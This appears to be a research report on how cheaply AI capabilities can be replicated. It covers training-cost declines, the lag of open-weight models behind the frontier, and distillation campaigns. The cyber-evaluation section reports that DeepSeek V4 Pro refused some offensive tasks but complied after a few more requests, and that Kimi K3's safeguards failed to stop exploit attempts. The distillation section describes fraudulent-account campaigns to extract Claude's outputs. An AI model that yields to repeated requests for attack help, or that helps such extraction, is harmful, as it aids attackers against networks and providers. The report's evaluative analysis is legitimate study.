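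The cost has fallen further since. By February, nanochat's leaderboard listed a run of 2.76 hours, and a record of 1.65 hours was set on 14 March 2026, according to RepoPilot, which generates summaries of software projects. At the same rental price, the 1.65-hour run costs about $40, which means the cost has fallen by an average factor of 2.7 per year since 2019.

The recent part of the decline was much faster. When Karpathy first released nanochat in October 2025, matching GPT-2 took about 12 hours, according to Willison's *nanochat*. That is seven times as long as the March record, on the same type and number of chips. Concentrated effort on a small, public problem can evidently produce a much faster decline than a seven-year average would predict, but that doesn't mean the pace will last.

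### Why the cost falls

Two of the causes are easy to distinguish in principle. Chips get cheaper for the work they do, and developers need less work from them. Pilz and colleagues write the performance p that a developer gets for an investment of i dollars as

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

where fₕ converts dollars into operations and fₐ converts operations into performance. Their example is a program that classifies photographs with 93% accuracy. Training one cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a decline of at least 3.8 times a year. Over roughly the same period, the operations available per dollar doubled about every two years, or 1.4 times a year, and the operations needed halved every nine months, or 2.5 times a year. Multiplying these gives 3.6 times a year, close to the observed figure.

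For GPT-2, the price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to $3 while the number of chip-hours fell from 5,376 to about 24. An H100 does far more work in an hour than a TPU v3, so the second drop reflects both better hardware and better methods. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* separates the two for a related contest that ran from 2024 to 2026. Almost all of the time saved came from using fewer operations. Running the same operations faster contributed a factor of only 1.1, but the starting program was already highly optimised by 2024, which left little room for that kind of gain.

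Better data can reduce the operations needed, just as a better algorithm can. Within a month of Sky-T1, s1 scored higher on the AIME with the same base model, and its final training run took 7 GPU-hours instead of 152. Muennighoff and colleagues achieved this by choosing examples carefully and using a different teacher model. When they trained on 1,000 examples picked at random, the model scored 36.7% on the AIME, compared with 50.0% for their selected set. When they trained on all 59,000 examples, it scored 53.3%, solving only one more problem than with the selected set.

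Access to a stronger model also lowers the cost of replication, though the savings can easily be attributed to hardware and algorithms instead. The Qwen model scored 26.7% on the AIME before s1's training and 50.0% after 26 minutes of training on Gemini's solutions. The researchers raised the score to 56.7% without further training, by adding the word "Wait" when the model tried to stop thinking. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their examples merely activated reasoning that Qwen had already been exposed to in pre-training, much as Gudibande and colleagues argued about fine-tuning and factual knowledge.

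DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, is an older example. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, notes that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capability with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, the teacher model. Like the headline costs, efficiency estimates that include only the student's training leave out the teacher's, so they count access to a teacher as technical progress.

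### How fast is training getting more efficient?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They first put models on a common scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their model predicts each score as

score = σ(α · (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. This lets them compare an old model with a new one even if nobody has run both on the same test.

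They then relate capability to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with exp(Δb / k) times less compute. Ho and colleagues found Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, so the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

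Most of the uncertainty is in k. To estimate it, Ho and colleagues needed several models of different sizes made with the same recipe, and they had enough data for only three families, all from Meta. The first two LLaMA generations imply fivefold and fourfold gains per year, and Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold gain. The full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. They did exclude distilled models, so the sixfold estimate leaves out distillation, the most convenient shortcut for followers.

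An estimate specifically for followers is much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) measured the fall, between 2023 and 2025, in the least training compute any model had used to reach a given level of capability. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. Allowing for other evidence, Scher expects about 20-fold. A commenter on the post accepted 16- to 26-fold as reasonable for reaching benchmark scores, but thought it overstated real catch-up. The commenter also thought the older estimate of threefold a year was too low.

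In the Epoch AI essay, Ho later guessed that the gain is 10 times a year once post-training is included. The essay acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Extrapolating from a few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would be a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times, a year. Statistical models avoid such results by making more assumptions. An earlier model by Ho and colleagues assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

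Some of the apparent agreement between sources is also accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists an Epoch AI estimate that compute needs halve every eight months alongside a guess by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, of a fourfold improvement a year and a threefold yearly improvement reported by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) in *The Price of Progress*. The last figure is for the cost of running models, so it cannot confirm an estimate about training them.

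Another objection is that the rate may depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared old and new methods experimentally. In very small runs of around 10¹⁵ operations, all the innovations they tested together reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 7.9. The reduction grew with scale, and they estimate a factor of about 3,360 for runs near the frontier. Most of this comes from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and amount of data. The experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ operations, so the larger figure depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, likewise describes innovations that have little effect or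 even do harm in small runs and help only in large ones.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to reach a capability, without distilled models | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher | Least compute used so far to reach a capability, with distilled models | 20 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI | Personal estimate, with post-training | 10 | 2–50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gains from tested innovations at 10²³ operations, as an annual rate | 2.2 | Not given |
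| Karpathy | Dollars to match GPT-2, hardware included | 2.5 | One observed case |

The GPT-2 series is the only row measured in dollars, and it ranks near the bottom even though it includes savings from cheaper hardware. That fits the finding that small runs gain less from new methods. The series also covers the years before reasoning models, and for most of the period few people were trying to lower the cost of GPT-2. Six is a defensible central figure for larger models, but it is too uncertain for a plan to depend on the true rate being close to it.

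### Projecting the cost

If the cost falls by a constant factor g each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

where C₀ is the cost when the capability first appears. The table applies this to a capability that cost $100 million to train.

| Annual factor g | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | $40 million | $16 million | $6.4 million | 5.0 years |
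| 6 | $17 million | $2.8 million | $460,000 | 2.6 years |
| 10 | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 | 2.0 years |
| 20 | $5 million | $250,000 | $12,500 | 1.5 years |

The sixfold estimate is in operations rather than dollars, so using it alone assumes that chip prices stay the same. If the operations available per dollar also keep doubling every two years, g becomes 6 × 1.4, or about 8.5, and the cost after three years is about $160,000. A chip shortage would tend to lower g.

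The rate g is unlikely to stay constant for long. As the replica gets cheaper, its training run gets smaller, and so do the gains that depend on large runs. The third sixfold reduction may therefore be harder than the first. The rate would also fall for followers who rely on distillation if frontier developers stopped selling access to their best models, or if nobody released a strong new base model.

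Some costs hardly fall at all. Chip rental is most of the cost of a $100 million run, but engineers, data and failed experiments do not become six times cheaper each year. If they add a fixed $2 million, the total third-year cost is $2.46 million, more than five times what the formula gives. Flaws in the benchmarks used to estimate g also carry over into the formula. Sky-T1 matched o1-preview in mathematics, but matching it in science would have cost far more. The cost of reaching a benchmark score can therefore fall sharply while the cost of the full capability stays high.

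The cost can also fall faster than projected. A new method can cut it all at once, as reasoning training did for mathematics. Releasing a model's weights has a more drastic effect, because everyone else's training cost drops to zero that day.

### The rising cost of the frontier

The price of any fixed capability is falling, but the leading developers spend more each year to reach new ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

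Very little of that money goes to the final training run of any one model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has clarified that this includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post points out that, since the disclosure covers only "most" models, the largest ones, such as Fable and Mythos, could have used more. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $160 million, well under 1% of a year's spending at the current rate. The rest pays for experiments, other models and serving customers.

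A follower that knows a capability is possible can skip some of the leaders' exploratory experiments, so it saves more than a comparison of final training runs suggests. A follower trying to overtake the leaders saves much less, because it has to run its own experiments. The leaders benefit from the same efficiency gains and can use them to build more capable models instead of cutting costs.

### Training a replica and running one

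A developer pays for training once, but whoever runs the model pays for every hour it runs, and large open-weight models need expensive machines. At one byte per parameter, the weights of DeepSeek's R1 take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight standard H100s. The model therefore needs two servers, which rent for about $48 an hour, or $420,000 a year. Storing each parameter in half a byte would let it fit on one server, usually with some loss of quality. Sky-T1 and s1 each have 32 billion parameters and, at two bytes per parameter, fit on a single H100, which rents for about $3 an hour.

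Mozilla reports that in September 2026 the best model that could run on one server was ten points below the top score on a widely used general index, and the best that could run on a single GPU was 23 points below. In Mozilla's developer survey, 27% of respondents named high infrastructure or compute costs as a difficulty, more than named any other.

Running costs are falling as well. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about three to better algorithms. Mozilla's figures for the cheapest model in the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, show a 60-fold decline in 45 months, or about threefold a year. But in August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times, the first increase Mozilla recorded for an open-weight model.

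Reasoning models also shift part of the cost from training to use. s1 needed about 7,300 tokens of reasoning per problem to score 57% on the AIME. A follower can therefore save on training but still pay a lot to serve many people or run thousands of agents.

A single attacker pays much less. Two servers for a day cost about $1,150, and a hosting company that already runs the model will sell individual answers for far less. Hardware limits how many copies of a large replica a modestly funded group can run and for how long, but it does not stop the group from using one.

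## How far behind the frontier are the replicas?

As replication gets cheaper, more developers can afford to build a replica. The lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of capability and the first replica matching it. Estimates from 2026 range from just over one month to eight months, and much of the difference comes from the choice of test.

Nearly all of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they leave out followers who keep their models closed. Those followers can catch up faster. On scores listed by Epoch AI, Meta's closed model Muse Spark roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026, two months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

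### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually calculate a replica's lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high and measuring the time from then until the replica's weights became public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for major releases since 2024, using the Progress Index, the testing company Artificial Analysis's scale for comparing models over time. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

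The lag depends on which release date is used. Customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's service from 24 October, which gives a lag of 53 days. The later release of the weights matters more for misuse, because Moonshot could still filter requests until then. The lag also grows each day until a better open-weight model comes out, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days.

The gap in scores on a given day is a different measure. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the same scale, 31 points above K3.1 Pro. Such gaps change as developers release new models. In October, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reported that Artificial Analysis expected the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights to cut the gap on its Intelligence Index, a separate scale, from 12 points to 3. Six weeks later, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*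 (EconoTimes, 2026) gave the gap as 11 to 12 points. Closed developers had released stronger models in the meantime, though Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in that index from time to time.

Preparing for a new capability to spread requires a forecast of how long followers will take to reach today's frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) made one in July 2026 by fitting trend lines to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the models it had already matched, but scaling01 expected Moonshot to need 8.6 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations on 7 April. The trend for Chinese developers as a group implied 11 months. The forecasts are longer than Kimi K3's lag because Mythos Preview was well ahead of anything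 Kimi K3 had matched.

K3.1 Pro offers an imperfect check on that forecast. Its weights came out almost seven months after Mythos Preview's launch, and Raschka's figures imply that it scored above Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates within one point of Mythos Preview. The release came slightly before 7 November, the start of the forecast's 90% range for Moonshot. But the forecast used ECI and Raschka used another index, so Moonshot may have been early on Raschka's index but not on ECI.

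### General capability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months). The average gap on its Epoch Capabilities Index was 7 points, about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. For a few weeks in 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model's score, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

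Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months, with a gap of 8 points. For each day in that period, it compared the best open-weight model available with every earlier holder of the top score. Because the scores are uncertain, it redrew the benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the scores each time. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the redraws.

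That rule is generous to open-weight models, because a closed model has to be clearly better before it counts as ahead. Noisier scores therefore produce a shorter lag. If the open-weight model must instead have the higher central estimate, the lag rises from four months to six on the same data.

Raschka's figures for individual models fall in a similar range. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights were released on 1 December 2026. Anyone could already download the stronger K3.1 Pro, so Ergo's lag is a poor measure of how far behind open-weight models were in general.

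In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Although most leading Chinese models have open weights, this average isn't directly comparable with the 3.5-month figure, because it leaves out Llama, which led the open-weight models for part of that time, and counts two models as equal only if they are within one ECI point.

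Models small enough for a home computer are further behind. In 2025 Epoch AI looked at models that could run on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost less than $2,500. The card can hold a model of roughly 40 billion parameters at about half a byte per parameter, with room left for the text being processed. The best such models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index, 7.4 on the science test GPQA Diamond and 12.4 in a public arena where users vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Mozilla's more recent 23-point gap for single-GPU models compares models on the same day and can't be converted into months.

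### Unseen tests and cyber skills

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found a much longer lag by using tests that the developer had not chosen. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI, 2026). It put the models on one scale using a simpler version of Ho and colleagues' formula, applied to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Every 200 points on that scale roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. V4 Pro performed close to the level of GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as models only two months old.

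The UK institute's cyber study, published in July 2026, found a lag that falls between those two figures. AISI gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. The easiest require some technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually require ten years of it. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, then the most cyber-capable open-weight model, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind the best closed models.

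AISI also tested the models on simulated network attacks, which require planning and carrying out a long series of steps. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few simulations, and because a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The published lag of four to seven months combines both kinds of test. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

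Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, also in July 2026. On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, Kimi K3 averaged 17, and the best American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Kimi K3 scored 32%, but Kimi K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 tasks. The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months.

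Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had done so before, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, someone who can retry freely has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But on a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders.

The assessment also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack networks. AISI similarly found that V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, usually in reverse engineering, but complied after a few more requests. An open-weight replica may be the first model to offer these capabilities to an attacker whom a closed provider's safeguards would stop.

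AISI and CAISI appear not to have published a test of K3.1 Pro. Its general results are strong: it came fourth on the Intelligence Index at launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. The evidence on its hacking skills comes from Moonshot. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed these skills growing as it scaled up training, and removed security-related data before the open release. A version trained without this step solved 90.5% of the tasks in an internal exploit-writing test within three attempts, while the released version solved 81.0%.

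That is a small reduction from a high level. It also can't be compared with Kimi K3's zero out of 41, because Moonshot used different software and gave the model the source code and a hint. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, but outsiders cannot check this because it depends on an internal test.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | Replica | Test | Lag in months |
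|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | Progress Index | 3.1 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 2.1 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | 2 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's own selection | 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 |

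Kimi K3's lag behind the frontier is more than three times as long on ECI as on the Intelligence Index. scaling01 attributes this largely to the mix of tasks, since agentic work and short coding problems, both of which Kimi K3 is good at, make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. ECI draws on a wider range of tests, including FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which Kimi K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Moonshot's launch material had a similar slant to the Intelligence Index. Of the 35 benchmarks it reported, 24 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cyber skills, biology or chemistry.

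Benchmark tuning is the most disputed explanation. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can easily raise their scores on public benchmarks by building practice tasks that closely resemble them. They work at the research firm SemiAnalysis, where staff preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 outscored it on the firm's own selection of tests. They think part of the reason is that Anthropic's software around the model is better. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones.

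CAISI's results give some support to this. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. CAISI belongs to the government of a rival country, but it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results.

Tuning may not explain the whole difference, however. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so at least that figure was accurate. V4 Pro also trailed Opus by 14 points on CAISI's cyber benchmark, which uses challenges from a university's training platform, even though CAISI does not class that benchmark as held out. V4 Pro may be weaker at that kind of work, and DeepSeek may have reported the tests that suited the model. To separate tuning from a real weakness, testers would need fresh versions of the public benchmarks,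 with the same kinds of task at the same difficulty.

Weak elicitation, by contrast, makes open-weight models look further behind than they are. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example by adjusting its instructions and tools. AISI made no special effort to do this for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only a few tests because of how the institutes had to host the model. An attacker with one goal could spend weeks adapting a model to it, and AISI's estimate of the lag doesn't account for that.

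Unreleased models, by contrast, make the measured lag too short, because lag studies can only count models that testers have scored. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch and three and a half months before the public got Claude Fable 5. A replica of Fable 5 is therefore further behind Anthropic than its measured lag suggests. Such delays are not new, though. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it.

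### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight models are catching up with the frontier faster than they used to. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to beat each era's first major closed model. By their count, this time has roughly halved with each era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the agentic era.

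Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and this trend depends on which models were chosen. GPT-5.2 was on sale at about the same time as Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to beat it. If GPT-5.2 marked the start of the agentic era instead, the lag would have fallen by less than a third rather than by half.

Other general measures show no clear direction. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from 3.5 months to four, but Epoch changed its method between the two studies, and four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval. In Raschka's series, Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 was almost as close to the frontier as K3.1 Pro in 2026, with larger lags in between. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, but never on ECI.

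There is no good evidence that the lag is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presents CAISI's report on V4 Pro as a sign that Chinese models are losing ground, but CAISI describes a lag of roughly eight months and gives no rate at which it is growing.

The strongest evidence that the lag is shrinking comes from cyber skills. AISI compared older and newer models on the same tasks and found that the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. But GLM-5.2 had only matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier, and AISI says the result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later estimate by Epoch AI's Barry, puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at the upper end of AISI's 4–7 month range. The cyber lag probably shrank between 2025 and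 mid-2026, but there is no sign yet that it has shrunk further.

### The lag and the falling cost

The cost of a fixed capability can fall quickly while the lag stays the same, because the lag is measured against a frontier that keeps moving. If a capability costs $100 million when it first appears and the cost falls sixfold a year, a developer that matches it four months later still has to spend about $55 million. Only a few companies can afford that. After two years the cost is down to $2.8 million, and many more could build it.

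The models also differ in running cost. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far. On short tasks that V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

Much of that saving comes from comparing a new, cheap model with an older flagship. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability released the month before, and found that V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the benchmark. Closed developers also cut the price of old capabilities, but they can still monitor their customers.

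People who download an open-weight replica pay nothing to train it. If a capability reaches open-weight models in four months, the sixfold annual fall in training cost hardly matters to them.

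## How much do followers depend on copying, and can it be stopped?

A follower that trains on a frontier model's answers needs access to that model, so its developer has some influence over how fast the follower catches up. If followers depend heavily on those answers, cutting off their access will slow them down. If they rely mainly on their own researchers, chips and training methods, stricter controls will have little effect on them and will mostly inconvenience honest customers. There is good evidence that followers copy on a large scale, but much less evidence about how much copying contributes to their progress.

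### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed public account. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run many accounts at once. In June, Anthropic told the US Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 more accounts, according to Caixin Global (2026). The table also includes the Alibaba figures from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the Washington think tank SCSP.

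| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million, from 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

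MiniMax accounted for nearly four fifths of the February total and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Alibaba's figure comes to about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily make. A provider therefore has to compare accounts to spot a campaign. In the February cases, Anthropic found huge numbers of similar prompts, and in DeepSeek's case it also found shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It traced the accounts to companies through network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

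SCSP cautions that these are the provider's own counts, which nobody outside the company has verified. Anthropic competes with all four companies and used the February post to argue for keeping controls on chip exports to China.

OpenAI made a similar complaint to the House of Representatives in February. It alleged that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and had written code to collect its models' answers automatically, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Lawfare reports that Google has described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

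After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, said that the company had built an internal platform for distilling American models and had used Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reported this exchange. China also rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Outside researchers complained that the US government had offered no evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

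Xia's reply is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, which leaves five weeks rather than two. A developer can also add another model's answers late in training, when a fine-tuning run may take only hours. Five weeks is far too short for most of K3's knowledge to have come from Fable, but it is long enough for Moonshot to have used Fable's answers to improve a nearly finished model.

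The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the strongest official claim in a joint cybersecurity advisory in September. They accused StepFun and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) as well as the four companies Anthropic had accused, and called distillation the "critical core" of model development at all six. They also wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed. One of them, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, which may explain part of the mismatch. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for others to modify. These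 discrepancies don't clear the companies, but they are a reason to be careful with the advisory's broader claim about how central copying is.

### The case that copying matters greatly

Anthropic argues that Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It says observers who don't know about the copying wrongly conclude that Chinese developers have overcome the chip shortage through innovation. In a joint November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China similarly found that much of China's apparent progress depends on extracted capabilities.

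The companies' alleged behaviour supports this view. They would probably not have run thousands of accounts for text of little value, and MiniMax's overnight switch suggests that its staff badly wanted the newest answers. Most of the traffic was aimed at coding and agentic work, which are difficult to learn from ordinary web pages. Copying also makes up for a shortage of chips, because the American provider's machines generate the training text.

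The White House said in a memorandum of 23 April 2026 that models built by unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original, but let foreign companies sell products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" for much less money. Kratsios, who signed it, added that developers who build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If that is right, copying makes followers look closer to the frontier than they are.

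### The case that its effect is overstated

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, responded to Anthropic in the Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is a lot for post-training (the comparable Olmo 3 dataset had 20 billion), and Lambert accepts that it could make a real difference. But it is only 1 to 3% of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

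Collecting the text is also the easy part. Researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's answers makes a student worse, so a follower has to experiment to find out which answers help. The best models now also depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, where most of the computing power goes into generating the model's own attempts, which the follower can't buy from anybody else. Chinese developers' published research shows that they are very good at this kind of training.

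DeepSeek allegedly collected 150,000 exchanges, which Lambert considers negligible, but he may be underestimating their effect. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a model's AIME score with only 1,000 worked solutions. However, that model was poor at long reasoning to begin with, whereas DeepSeek had been training its own reasoning models for more than a year and so may have had less to gain.

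A follower that lost access to Claude could get training data from other sources. American developers pay mathematicians, doctors and other experts to write out solutions for their models to learn from, and China has plenty of people who could do the same work. This would be slower and more expensive than querying a model, which is presumably why followers prefer to copy. Followers also do their own engineering. Chan, testifying to the House select committee in April 2026, described Chinese work on making models cheaper to run, such as a version of Kimi K2 built to store its parameters in four bits each. Toner, who told senators that the evidence of copying is strong, thinks copying is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason that Chinese companies follow so closely.

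The timing fits her view better than the agencies'. By SCSP's reading of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the copying campaigns from "at least late 2024", when most of that narrowing had already happened. But followers may have copied earlier without anyone noticing, and a lot of ChatGPT's output was on the open web by then. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and says benchmark data can't separate them from the effects of distillation.

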